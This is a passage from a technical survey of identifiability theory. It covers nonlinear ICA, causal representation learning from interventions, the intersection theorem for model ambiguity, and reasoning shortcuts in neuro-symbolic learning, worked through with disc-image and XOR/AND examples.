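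The proof compares two models that give the same distribution of x for every u. A first step removes any measurement noise, provided that the noise meets a mild technical condition. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for u₀ then cancels everything that doesn't depend on both x and u, including the unknown stretching by the mixing function. Inverting L leaves

T(z) = A T̃(ẑ) + c

where ẑ and T̃ belong to the rival model, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. This is weaker than ICA equivalence because A can still blend statistics of different factors.

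Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if each factor has at least two statistics and the functions involved are smooth enough, A splits into blocks, one per factor, so each learned factor depends on a single true one. With only one statistic per factor, the same holds if that statistic is not monotonic, as with z². For Gaussians with varying mean and variance, z can differ from ẑ only by a shift and a scale, provided that the rival model is Gaussian too. This is because, within a block, both z and z² must be linear combinations of ẑ and ẑ², plus a constant. If z contained ẑ², then z² would contain ẑ⁴, which no such combination includes.

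The theorem on blocks does not cover Gaussians whose means shift with u while their variances stay fixed, as in the last row of the table above. Rotating the factors and their means together then gives a different model with the same data distribution for every value of u, however many there are.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner describe the Gaussian family as too simple for their theorem even when both mean and variance vary, but their stated condition doesn't support this. It requires that the statistics' pairs of first and second derivatives not be proportional to each other. For z and z², the pairs are (1, 0) and (2z, 2), which are not proportional for any z. The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues also covers Gaussians whose mean and variance both vary.

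In simulations with five Gaussian factors and 40 time segments of 1,000 samples, the identifiable autoencoder learned factors whose average correlation with their matched true factors was above 0.95. A standard variational autoencoder and two variants designed to separate factors failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also built data in which one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. Time-contrastive learning then classified the segments well without separating the factors, much as a neuro-symbolic model can predict labels well with the wrong concepts. The theory of time-contrastive learning assumes that optimal classification requires exact knowledge of the factors' distributions, but with finite data a cruder cue was enough to classify the segments well. The identifiable autoencoder avoided this failure because it must model the whole observation.

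After publication, Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew a claim that their theorem extends to discrete observations. The proof requires a one-to-one map from factors to observations, and a map from continuous factors to discrete data cannot be one-to-one. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible with discrete data, but showing this would require a different proof.

### Doing without an observed auxiliary variable

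Often nobody has recorded a suitable u. Other theorems restrict the mixing function instead, and *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) surveys several of them. Some assume a particular form, such as a linear mixture followed by a separate distortion of each observed variable, or a function that preserves angles. Others assume sparsity, where each observed variable depends on only some of the factors. Sparsity is plausible when the factors describe separate objects in a picture, since most pixels show only one object, but less plausible for lighting, which affects every pixel.

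Nguyen and Fu's own condition allows every factor to affect every observed variable, and the factors don't have to be independent. It requires their influences to be diverse, which roughly means that each factor must raise one observed variable and lower another, both much more strongly than the other factors do. So n factors need at least 2n observed variables. Their method searches for a mixing function that reproduces the data while spreading out these influences as much as possible.

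Multi-view methods use several observations of the same factors, such as recordings from different kinds of sensor, each with its own mixing function. These methods can recover the factors if the views differ enough.

### Unlabelled environments

Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, keeps the environments but removes their labels. The hidden vector comes from a Gaussian mixture, so one of K Gaussian components is chosen at random with fixed weights and the vector is drawn from it. Each component acts like an unobserved value of u. In exchange, Wu restricts the mixing function f to be piecewise affine. It divides the hidden space into finitely many regions and applies one invertible affine rule (a matrix and a shift) in each. Neural networks with ReLU activations compute continuous functions of this kind. Wu also allows f to jump at the borders between regions and to send several hidden vectors to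 the same observation.

Each rule turns each component into another Gaussian, which Wu calls an atom. In any region where the same set of rules can produce the observations, the density of x is a weighted sum of atoms. A finite sum of distinct Gaussians is determined by its values on any small open region. So if the atoms within each model are distinct, two models that fit the data equally well must have the same atoms.

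The learner still has to work out which atoms belong to the same rule. Wu's next condition requires a boundary in the space of observations at which exactly one rule appears or disappears, so that rule's K atoms, one for each component, appear or disappear together. These atoms must also belong to a single rule in the rival model. Comparing the two rules gives an affine map from the rival's mixture to the true one, so the hidden distribution is known up to an affine map.

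Wu uses a function that folds the hidden space to show that this boundary condition is necessary. A simple version is x = f(z) = |z|, which has one rule for positive z and another for negative z. Neither rule produces an x below zero, so both disappear at the same boundary and the condition fails. Suppose one mixture has means 1 and 3, another has means −1 and 3, and both have weights 0.3 and 0.7 and unit variances. They give the same distribution of |z|, because taking the absolute value hides the sign of the first mean. But the means are 2 apart in one mixture and 4 apart in the other, while the variances are equal, so no affine map turns one mixture into the other.

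Recovering f as well requires that every rule have a boundary of this kind and that no affine map except the identity leave the mixture unchanged. The second condition replaces sufficient variability. Once the two hidden mixtures are aligned, comparing any rule with its counterpart in the rival model gives an affine map that preserves the mixture. By the second condition, this map is the identity, so the two rules are the same.

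The two days of disc pictures, pooled without their dates, illustrate what the symmetry condition excludes. The 45-degree rotation changes the mixture, but flipping the sign of position or brightness does not, because both days are centred on zero. If the averages of both position and brightness shift on the second day, the sign flips also change the mixture and no symmetry remains. Two unlabelled components then meet the condition, whereas the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues would need five labelled values of u. Wu shows that two components are enough for almost every choice of parameters, however many factors there are. Wu also shows that for Gaussian factors the labelled condition implies the symmetry condition.

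Two components alone give a weaker result than the labelled theorem. The remaining affine map can mix the factors, so Wu needs further conditions, including independence of the factors within each component, to reduce the ambiguity to order, scale and shift. Recovering the hidden vector behind each observation also requires f to be one-to-one. An earlier theorem by Kivva and colleagues also used unlabelled Gaussian mixtures, but it required f to be continuous and one-to-one even to recover the mixing function.

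All of Wu's theorems assume as many observed variables as hidden factors, which excludes the usual case of an image with thousands of pixels and a few factors. The conditions hold for almost all parameters if each region's rule can be chosen freely. For continuous functions, including ordinary ReLU networks, the rules of neighbouring regions must agree along their shared border, and Wu only conjectures that the boundary conditions still hold in almost all cases.

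## What do interventions add when the hidden factors cause one another?

An auxiliary variable helps only if the factors are independent once its value is fixed. This condition fails when one factor influences another. Causal representation learning relies on interventions instead.

### When one factor causes another

Take the pictures of a disc again, and put a lamp at the right-hand edge of the scene, so that the disc is brighter the farther right it is. Let its position z₁ be a standard Gaussian and its brightness be

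z₂ = z₁ + e₂

where the noise e₂ is another standard Gaussian, independent of position, that stands for everything else that affects brightness. Position and brightness now have a correlation of about 0.71, so a method that looks for independent factors will reject them. It can accept z₁ and e₂ = z₂ − z₁ instead, where e₂ is the disc's surplus brightness for its position. Dating the pictures can make this worse. If the variances of z₁ and e₂ change from day to day while the lamp stays put, position and surplus brightness are independent on every day, and with enough variation the theorems of nonlinear ICA guarantee recovery of the wrong pair. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call a model that replaces the factors with their noises a "spurious ICA solution".

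Surplus brightness and position together carry the same information as brightness and position, but an intervention can distinguish the two pairs. If an experimenter switches off the lamp and lights the disc from within at a random level, brightness stops depending on position and nothing else in the scene changes. Surplus brightness, however, becomes correlated with position. Von Kügelgen and colleagues distinguish causal variables as the ones that interventions act on.

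Recovering the causal graph, the field's other goal, is hard even when the variables are observed. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a chain X → Y → W with linear effects and Gaussian noise. The reversed chain can produce exactly the same data, and so can a model in which Y causes both X and W. But changing X changes W only in the original chain. When the variables are hidden, the learner has to infer the factors and the causal graph together.

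### Kinds of intervention

A factor's mechanism is the rule that computes it from its direct causes and its noise. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the rest of the model, including the mixing function, unchanged. Each environment corresponds to one intervention or to none.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of intervention in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*. A soft intervention changes how a factor depends on its direct causes, as when someone moves the lamp farther away and brightness becomes 0.5z₁ + e₂. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but leaves the factor random, as when the disc glows from within at a random level. A do-intervention sets the factor to a fixed value. Strictly, soft interventions include the other two, but below "soft" means an intervention that need not be perfect. Some papers call this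 "imperfect" instead.

The targets are known if the learner knows which factors each intervention changed. Paired data, a form of weak supervision, show the same scene before and after an intervention, while unpaired data are separate samples from each environment. All the theorems below use unpaired data, which Squires and colleagues consider more realistic in fields such as biology.

### A soft intervention on a two-factor chain

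Suppose a rival model has the right position but uses ẑ₂ = z₂ + z₁ in place of brightness. Its mixing function subtracts the position before drawing the disc, so it produces the same pictures as the true model. The table compares the two mechanisms in four environments.

| Environment | True brightness z₂ | Rival factor ẑ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | z₁ + e₂ | 2z₁ + e₂ |
| Position varies more | z₁ + e₂ | 2z₁ + e₂ |
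| Lamp farther away (soft) | 0.5z₁ + e₂ | 1.5z₁ + e₂ |
| Disc lit from within (perfect) | e₂′ | z₁ + e₂′ |

In the first three environments, the rival is a valid causal model. It has the same graph, the intervention on position does not change its second mechanism, and moving the lamp weakens the influence of position on ẑ₂, as a soft intervention can. More soft interventions of this kind would not rule it out. Squires and colleagues give the general version, in which the rival can add any multiple of the parent to the child.

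The last environment rules out the rival, because ẑ₂ still depends on position after an intervention that should have removed the dependence. But the learner has to assume that the intervention was perfect. A learner who allows for soft interventions could read the last row as the influence weakening again, from 2 to 1.

An intervention that changes only the noise is even weaker. If the lamp stays put and e₂ varies more, surplus brightness is independent of position in every environment, so even the arrow is in doubt. Theorems about soft interventions therefore usually exclude this case.

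### One perfect intervention per factor

Squires and colleagues assume that both the causal model and the mixing function are linear. Their method compares inverse covariance matrices between environments, and the disc shows why this works. For Gaussian factors, −2 log p(z) is a sum of squares, plus a constant:

- no intervention: z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)²
- position with variance 4: z₁²/4 + (z₂ − z₁)²
- brightness from within, with variance 1: z₁² + z₂²

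Subtracting the first line from the second leaves −¾z₁², a single square. Subtracting the first line from the third leaves z₂² − (z₂ − z₁)², which cannot be written with fewer than two squares. In general, the difference has rank one if the target has no causes and rank two otherwise, and a linear mixing function does not change the rank. The learner can therefore start with the factors that have no causes, recover each from its single square, and then work down the graph.

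Observational data and one perfect intervention on each factor determine the causal graph, the factors and which factor each intervention targets, up to the order and scale of the factors. If the interventions are soft and change more than the noise, one per factor determines only which factors are direct or indirect causes of which others.

In the worst case, d interventions are also necessary. Without an intervention on brightness, surplus brightness stays independent of position in every environment, however much position varies, so a model without an arrow fits all the data.

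Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, keep the linear causal model, require Gaussian noise, and let the mixing function be any smooth one-to-one function. The pixel covariances are then no longer informative in the same way, so they compare log densities instead. As in nonlinear ICA, the mixing function's stretching cancels when one environment's log density is subtracted from another's. Here, this leaves a quadratic expression in the factors, like the ones above. They prove that any rival model's factors must be an invertible linear transformation of the true ones, which reduces the problem to the linear case. One perfect intervention per factor again determines everything up to order and scale, even when the targets are unknown, provided the learner knows which data set involved no intervention.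 Soft interventions again determine only the ancestor relations.

### Without linear or Gaussian assumptions

Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the restrictions on the causal model too. Their theorem covers any number of factors and requires two different perfect interventions on each, but no observational data. The interventional data determine the factors up to ICA equivalence and the graph up to the matching relabelling.

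The proof compares a picture's probability density in two environments, where perfect interventions give brightness, z₂, different distributions, p̃ and p̃′. The ratio of the two densities is p̃(z₂)/p̃′(z₂), because the mixing function and every other mechanism cancel. In the rival model, both environments must also come from interventions on a single factor, ẑⱼ, so that model's ratio depends on ẑⱼ alone. Both models fit the data, so the ratios are equal. If the true ratio always rises or always falls with z₂, then z₂ is a function of ẑⱼ only. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian meets this condition. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, find that several identifiability proofs in both nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning use similar log-density ratios.

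The learner must know which two environments share a target, though not which factor it is, so the term "unknown targets" understates what the learner knows. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that knowing which single-factor interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the order of the factors.

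For two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only one perfect intervention on each, plus data without interventions. The ratio for brightness is then p̃₂(z₂)/p₂(z₂ | z₁), which involves both factors, and a model that assigns each intervention to the wrong factor might still fit the data. Their theorem excludes such models by requiring that some continuous function of the ratio have different averages in the ordinary environment and after the intervention on z₁. They argue that only finely tuned mechanisms would violate this condition. They conjecture that one intervention per factor is also enough for more than two factors, but their proof covers only two, and with n factors there are n! − 1 wrong ways to assign the targets, or 119 for five factors.

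In simulations with two factors, a separate model was fitted for each choice of causal graph and intervention targets. In most of the 50 runs, the correct choice fitted held-out data best, and only the correct choice approximately recovered the factors.

### When the graph is known in advance

In *Causal Component Analysis*, Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023) assume that the causal graph and the intervention targets are known, and try to recover only the hidden factors and their mechanisms. This prior knowledge is causal representation learning's nearest equivalent of a knowledge base, since an expert supplies part of the hidden structure before training. The mechanisms and the mixing function can be almost any smooth functions.

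A graph alone may not help identify the hidden factors. For two factors with the arrow z₁ → z₂, any joint density can be written as p(z₁) p(z₂ | z₁), so every smooth invertible recoding of the factors is compatible with the arrow. (This step is elementary and does not come from the paper.) Only missing arrows restrict the distribution, and even a graph with no arrows leaves the ambiguity of nonlinear ICA.

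Interventions do most of the work here as well. Liang and colleagues require each one to change the slope of the target's log density almost everywhere. If the old and new densities were all flat over the same small square, a rival model could rotate the factors inside that square without affecting any data set. For the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, with data from before any intervention, their theorems give the following:

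| Interventions | Learned factor 1 depends on | Learned factor 2 depends on | Learned factor 3 depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft per factor | z₁ | z₁, z₂ | z₁, z₂, z₃ |
| One perfect per factor | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
| One perfect on z₁, three perfect on z₂ and z₃ jointly | z₁ | z₂, z₃ | z₂, z₃ |

Extra soft interventions can narrow the first row. Six sufficiently varied ones on z₃ limit its mixture to z₃ and its direct cause z₂.

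Knowing the graph does not reduce the number of interventions needed in the worst case. Even with perfect interventions on all factors but one, the factors remain ambiguous if the one left out is caused by another factor. If the graph has no arrows, d − 1 interventions are enough, and d − 2 are not. The earlier example with three factors changed only one, which is one too few, so it allowed a rival that rotated brightness and size by an angle depending on position. For ten independent factors, the result of Liang and colleagues therefore requires ten data sets, whereas the theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner requires 21. Fewer are required because each intervention changes a single, known factor.

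Knowing the targets also removes the ambiguity of order. If the experimenter recorded that brightness changed in the third data set, the factor whose mechanism changed there is brightness. The graph alone is not always enough to name the factors. In z₁ → z₃ ← z₂, swapping z₁ and z₂ leaves the graph unchanged, just as swapping red lights and pedestrians leaves the rule "red light or pedestrian" unchanged.

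In simulations by Liang and colleagues, models with the correct graph recovered the factors accurately. Models built on the false assumption that the factors were independent did worse, and the gap widened as the causal influences grew stronger.

### General environments

Intervening on exactly one hidden factor is hard when nobody knows what the factors are. Some newer theorems allow general environments, in which an intervention may be soft, affect several factors at once, and have unknown targets.

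Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) obtained the first such result, for linear causal models, in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*. The whole graph is identifiable, but a factor can remain mixed with its surrounding parents, which are the direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. They also show that this ambiguity is essentially unavoidable in their setting.

An extension of the disc example, also derived here, shows why a factor's effects matter. Suppose brightness produces a halo of size z₃ = z₂ + e₃. If the rival model again uses ẑ₂ = z₂ + z₁, the halo's size becomes ẑ₂ − z₁ + e₃, so the rival needs an extra arrow from position to halo. A learner that looks for the graph with the fewest arrows will reject it. If position already affected the halo directly, the rival would need no extra arrow, and brightness could still be mixed with position. The halo has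 no effects, so it can still be mixed with brightness.

Ng and colleagues reach the same level of recovery with a general nonlinear mixing function, for nonlinear causal models with additive Gaussian noise. Their method first looks for a factor with no effects. Such a factor appears in the log density only through its own squared noise term, so the second derivative with respect to that factor is constant. A factor with nonlinear effects also appears in the terms for those effects, so its second derivative can vary. Once the method has found a factor with no effects, along with its causes, it fixes them and repeats the search among the rest.

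This requires many environments. Ng and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 14 for a chain of three factors, and the mechanisms cannot be linear in all of them. A 2026 revision of their paper withdraws an earlier claim that its result was stronger than Jin and Syrgkanis's.

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows how few environments can be enough to identify the factors when the causal model and the mixing function are both linear. For every two factors, some environment must target the first without the second, and another the second without the first. Six environments can do this for 20 factors, because each factor can be targeted in a different set of three environments, and there are 20 such sets. In general, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, d, whereas single-factor interventions require a number proportional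 to d. The factors are identifiable up to order and scale, even if the targets are unknown.

However, these environments are less general than those of Ng and colleagues. Each intervention must hold all its targets at a fixed value. The learner also needs data at two noise levels, and the ratio between the levels must differ from factor to factor. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding via Multi-domain Identifiable Representation* (2026) describes an alternative by Varıcı and colleagues that allows perfect interventions on unknown groups of factors. The matrix that records which interventions target which factors must have full row rank, so 20 factors need at least 20 interventions.

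The table lists the main results, all of which assume continuous factors. "Ancestors only" means the data determine which factors are ancestors of which, but not every arrow in the causal graph.

| Result | Mixing function | Causal model | Interventions | Remaining ambiguity in the factors | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per factor | Order and scale | Recovered |
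| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per factor | Mixing with ancestors | Ancestors only |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear, Gaussian | One perfect per factor | Order and scale | Recovered |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear, Gaussian | One soft per factor | Linear mixing | Ancestors only |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear | Nonparametric, two factors | One perfect per factor | ICA equivalence | Recovered |
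| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear | Nonparametric | Two perfect per factor | ICA equivalence | Recovered |
| Liang and colleagues | Nonlinear | Nonparametric | One perfect per factor, known targets | Separate rescaling | Given |
| Liang and colleagues | Nonlinear | Nonparametric | One soft per factor, known targets | Mixing with ancestors | Given |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear | General environments | Mixing with surrounding parents | Recovered |
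| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear | Nonlinear, additive Gaussian noise | General environments | Mixing with surrounding parents | Recovered |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | About log d, each fixing several factors | Order and scale | Recovered |

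## Can both kinds of ambiguity be written in the same form?

A wrong account of the hidden factors or concepts remains possible only if some model in the class can produce it and it leaves everything the learner observes unchanged. For hidden factors, a general theorem expresses these two conditions as the intersection of two sets. The condition for a reasoning shortcut has the same form, although its two sets behave differently.

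### The intersection theorem

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, describe a model as a pair (f, P). The mixing function f comes from a class F, and the distribution P of the factors comes from a class 𝒫. Suppose that (f₁, P₁) and (f₂, P₂) produce the same distribution of pictures. Draw a factor vector z from P₁, turn it into a picture with f₁, and read the picture with the inverse of f₂:

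A(z) = f₂⁻¹(f₁(z))

The pictures have the same distribution under both models, so the factors read off in this way must have distribution P₂. In other words, A carries P₁ to P₂. The converse also holds: if A carries P₁ to P₂, the two models produce the same pictures. Every ambiguity therefore belongs to both of these sets:

- A(F), the transformations f₂⁻¹ ∘ f₁ that one can form from two mixing functions in F
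- A(𝒫), the transformations that carry some distribution in 𝒫 to a distribution in 𝒫

The theorem states that the ambiguity of the whole class is exactly A(F) ∩ A(𝒫). It assumes that every mixing function is one-to-one and that all of them can produce the same set of pictures, so f₂⁻¹ can be applied to any picture f₁ produces.

Linear ICA shows how each assumption narrows the intersection. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) consider factors with variance 1. With linear mixing, A(F) contains only invertible matrices. Requiring independent factors leaves the rotations and reflections, since these preserve independent standard Gaussians. Allowing at most one Gaussian factor then removes those that mix factors. They state that only reorderings remain, but flipping a factor's sign also preserves its variance and independence, so the signs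 remain ambiguous too.

The ambiguity also depends on whether the learner knows the distribution of the factors. Xi and Bloem-Reddy compare linear ICA with factor analysis, an older linear method that fixes the factors as standard Gaussians. In factor analysis, every rotation of the factors is an ambiguity, but rescaling a factor is not, because its variance would no longer be 1. In ICA the distribution is unknown, so a model can rescale a factor and adjust the distribution to match.

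For data from several known environments with the same mixing function, Xi and Bloem-Reddy replace A(𝒫) with the intersection of one such set per environment. Adding an environment cannot increase the ambiguity but may leave it unchanged, so their conclusion that it shrinks each time is too strong. For example, suppose the disc, with independent position and brightness, is photographed on two days. If 𝒫 contains all independent distributions on both days, the 45-degree rotation belongs to A(𝒫) for both, because 𝒫 includes models in which position and brightness are standard Gaussians on both days. The rotation is ruled out only when we use the actual distributions, in which position has variance 4 on the second day. The theorem describes the worst model in the class, whereas the variability conditions in nonlinear ICA concern the true model.

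### The 2026 extensions

Squires and Ravikumar give a version for a single true model. Their sets contain only the transformations that start from that model's distribution and mixing function. Proving identifiability up to a group of harmless transformations, such as reorderings, means showing that the intersection of these sets lies inside the group.

Squires and Ravikumar also let the mixing be random. Xi and Bloem-Reddy allow noise only if it can be ignored when comparing models, as with suitable additive noise. Squires and Ravikumar allow any class of models that apply a one-to-one function to the concepts and then a random step that all the models share. The random step must turn any two different input distributions that the models can produce into different data distributions. Some mixtures of Gaussians meet this condition, with the component number as the concept and a random point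 from that component as the data, so the framework already covers discrete concepts.

Without this condition on the random step, a random rule can turn one model into another that produces the same data, even when no rule turns it back. In one of their examples, a concept has value a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4. Value a produces the observation u with probability 2/3 and v otherwise, while b always produces v. A rival concept has values c and d with probability 1/2 each, where c always produces u and d always produces v. Both models produce u half the time. A random rule turns the first concept into the second by changing b to d, and a to c with probability 2/3 or d with probability 1/3. No rule turns the second back into the first, because c always produces u and neither a nor b does. The condition excludes such pairs because they have different distributions of inputs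 that lead to the same data.

Yi and colleagues extend the theorem to data that come with an attribute a, which can be an environment, an auxiliary variable or an intervention. If two models produce the same pictures for every observed value of a, a single transformation τ must link their mixing functions and carry the rival's factor distribution to the true one for all those values at once. They express the second requirement through the log-density ratio

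Δₐ(z) = log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀)

where a₀ is a reference value. The rival's ratio at any point must equal the true ratio at the transformed point.

For the two days of disc pictures, the ratio is Δ(z) = (3/8)z₁² − log 2, since only the variance of position changes. Suppose the rival's factors r₁ and r₂ are rotated by 45 degrees, so that z₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2. The ratio becomes (3/16)(r₁² + 2r₁r₂ + r₂²) − log 2. If r₁ and r₂ were independent on both days, the ratio would be a function of r₁ plus a function of r₂. The r₁r₂ term cannot be written as such a sum, so the rotation is excluded.

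As Yi and colleagues state it, the theorem assumes that every attribute gives positive density to the same region of factor space, so it does not cover an intervention that fixes brightness at one value. The hardest step is working out which transformations preserve the ratios, and this must still be done separately for each kind of model. In nonlinear ICA, that step is the argument from sufficient variability.

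### Shortcuts as an intersection

The condition for a reasoning shortcut can be written in the same way. The comparison is worked out here and does not come from the papers above, though each half of it is standard. Define two sets of remappings:

- R, the remappings α that some extractor in the model's class can realise
- L, the remappings that preserve the label, meaning that β\*(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g in the support

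If the true rules are given and the extractor is deterministic, the remappings that fit the training labels perfectly are exactly the members of R ∩ L. All of these except the identity are shortcuts, so the task has no deterministic shortcut when R ∩ L contains only the identity. Marconato and colleagues already include both conditions in their definition of a shortcut, and their counting formula counts the members of R that are also in L.

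The two ambiguities are similar in more than notation, because each maps hidden values to hidden values through an input. In Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem, one model generates the input from its hidden values and another infers hidden values from it. In a remapping, the world produces the input from the true concepts and the trained extractor infers concepts from it.

| | Hidden factors | Concepts |
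|---|---|---|
| What the model class allows | A(F): draw with one mixing function, read with the inverse of another | R: draw as the world does, read with a learned extractor |
| What the observations allow | A(𝒫): carry one allowed distribution to another | L: keep every training label correct |
| Ways to reduce the first set | Restrict the mixing function | Restrict the extractor |
| Ways to reduce the second set | Auxiliary variables, interventions | More informative rules, more combinations in training |
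| Usual goal | Only reordering and separate rescaling remain | Only the identity remains |

A second task that uses the same concepts would add another label-preserving set to the intersection, much as a second environment adds another condition on the factors.

### Collapses have no inverse

In Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem, every ambiguity can be undone, so none loses information. If A takes one model's factors to another's, exchanging the two models gives A⁻¹, which belongs to the same sets. The ambiguities need not form a group, because applying one after another may give a transformation that the class does not allow. For example, if the only mixing functions are f₁(z) = z and f₂(z) = z − 1, the class allows a shift by 1 in either direction but not a shift by 2.

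When the training data contain every combination of concepts, applying two label-preserving remappings in succession also preserves the label, as does the identity map. L is then a monoid, which is a set of maps that contains the identity and is closed under composition. It is generally not a group, because a group must also contain the inverse of each member, and some remappings, such as the one that collapses pedestrians into red lights, lose information and so have no inverse.

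If some combinations are missing from training, L need not even be a monoid. Suppose the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and training includes only 00 and 01. One remapping may map 00 to 11, which has the same label. Another may map 11 to 01, since 11 never occurs in training. Applying the first and then the second maps 00 to 01, which has the wrong label.

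The difference comes from how the models map an input to factors or concepts. In the hidden-factor theorems, this map is the inverse of a mixing function, so it must assign different hidden factors to different pictures. A concept extractor need not be an inverse. Wu notes that Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem needs one-to-one mixing functions, and instead allows several hidden vectors to produce the same picture, in which case the picture itself lacks the information to tell them apart. In a collapse, the picture still shows the pedestrian, but the extractor discards the distinction.

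### Only the label has to match

Collapses remain possible because a neuro-symbolic predictor only has to predict labels from inputs, not model the distribution of the inputs. A model that also had to generate the images could not use one concept for both pedestrians and red lights, so adding a reconstruction loss removes collapses.

L depends on which combinations of concepts occur, but not on how often they occur. Suppose 30% of training scenes contain only a red light and 2% contain only a pedestrian. An extractor that swaps the two names would find only a red light in 2% of scenes and only a pedestrian in 30%, but its likelihood would be the same. A hidden-factor model with a known, fixed distribution would rule out this swap, because it changes the distribution.

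Labels can also exclude errors that a model of the pictures would allow. If the pictures fall into four clearly separated clusters, one for each combination of two bits, a model of the pictures can find the clusters, but all 4! = 24 ways of naming them fit the pictures equally well. The labels eliminate many of these.

There are only finitely many lookup tables from concepts to concepts, whereas the alternative factors in unrestricted nonlinear ICA vary continuously. Extractors that spread their probability over several concept combinations also allow a continuous range of solutions, but under the extremality condition these exist only if a deterministic shortcut exists.

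### XOR and AND

An example with two bits shows how these differences interact. Suppose the true concepts are g₁ and g₂, training includes all four combinations, and either XOR or AND determines the label. XOR gives label 1 to 01 and 10, and label 0 to 00 and 11. AND gives label 1 only to 11. There are 4⁴ = 256 lookup tables that map each combination to one of the four combinations.

| Remappings that fit every label | XOR | AND |
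|---|---|---|
| Any extractor | 16 | 27 |
| Only one-to-one remappings | 4 | 6 |
| Only those within ICA equivalence | 4 | 2 |
| Per-concept extractors | 2 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues derive the 16 remappings for XOR. Each label comes from two combinations, and each combination can map to either of the two, which gives 2² × 2² = 16. With AND, the combinations 00, 01 and 10 share a label, so each can map to any of the three, while 11 must map to itself. This gives 3³ × 1 = 27 remappings, the same number as for the driving rule "red light or pedestrian", which is AND with 0 and 1 swapped.

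A one-to-one remapping can only permute combinations that share a label, so there are 2! × 2! = 4 such remappings for XOR and 3! × 1! = 6 for AND. The remaining 12 remappings for XOR and 21 for AND are collapses.

To see which permutations fall within ICA equivalence, place the four combinations at the corners of a square. For two bits, ICA equivalence allows exchanging the concepts and flipping the values of either one, which makes 2 × 2² = 8 maps. These are the eight rotations and reflections of the square. XOR gives one label to each diagonal pair of corners, and the four one-to-one remappings that preserve it are:

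- the identity
- exchanging the concepts, which swaps 01 with 10
- flipping both bits, which swaps 00 with 11 and 01 with 10
- exchanging the concepts and flipping both bits, which swaps only 00 with 11

All four remappings are symmetries of the square. For XOR, removing the collapses would therefore fully meet ICA's standard for identifiability, even though three of the four are reasoning shortcuts.

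AND is true at only one corner of the square, and only two of the square's symmetries keep that corner in place: the identity and the exchange of the two concepts. The other four permutations mix the concepts. One of them swaps 00 with 01 and leaves 10 and 11 alone, so the first learned bit is correct, but the second is 1 exactly when the two true bits are equal. Someone looking at the second bit alone could not relate it to either true concept. The rival disc model that rotated brightness and size by an angle depending on position had a similar flaw, because the meaning of one learned factor depended on another true factor.

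The ranking reverses when each concept has its own extractor. Suppose each bit has its own image and its own extractor, a₁ or a₂. For XOR, a₁(g₁) differs from g₁ exactly when a₂(g₂) differs from g₂. Because the two bits vary independently, both extractors are either always correct or always wrong, which leaves 2 remappings. Marconato and colleagues find the same two remappings when both images go through a single shared extractor.

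For AND, the combination 11 has label 1, so both readers must read a 1 as 1. The combination 01 has label 0, and since the second reader outputs 1, the first must read a 0 as 0. By the same argument, the combination 10 forces the second reader to read a 0 as 0. Only the identity mapping remains, so AND has no shortcuts here, although it has more than XOR under an unrestricted extractor. AND can determine the names because it treats 0 and 1 differently, while flipping both inputs leaves XOR unchanged.

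### What symmetries leave out

Several recent papers explain shortcuts through symmetries. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the constraints. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) describe the output-preserving relabellings as a group. A group contains only invertible maps, so it covers 4 of the 16 remappings for XOR and 6 of the 27 for AND.

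For Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's purpose, leaving out collapses can be harmless. They want an extractor to be uncertain between combinations that the labels do not distinguish, so they average its predictions over the group. For AND, averaging over the six permutations of 00, 01 and 10 already spreads the probability evenly over all three. But the result depends on the group, which they propose to find by searching for symmetries in a graph of the logical theory. If the search found only the symmetry that swaps the two concepts, averaging would mix 01 with 10 but leave 00 unchanged. A prediction of 00 would then look certain, although an unrestricted extractor can read 01 as 00 without affecting any label.

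Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, asks when symmetries account for every alternative. Here a symmetry can relabel the values of each concept separately but cannot exchange concepts, so for bits it can only flip some of them. Xu proves that such symmetries connect all the combinations that satisfy a Boolean rule exactly when those combinations form an affine coset, meaning that a set of flips closed under combination takes any one of them to all the others and to nothing else. The number of combinations must then be a power of two. Under XOR, flipping both bits connects 00 with 11 and 01 with 10, so both labels qualify. Under AND, label 0 does not qualify because it has three combinations, 00, 01 and 10, and flipping either bit or both takes one of them to 11, which has label 1.

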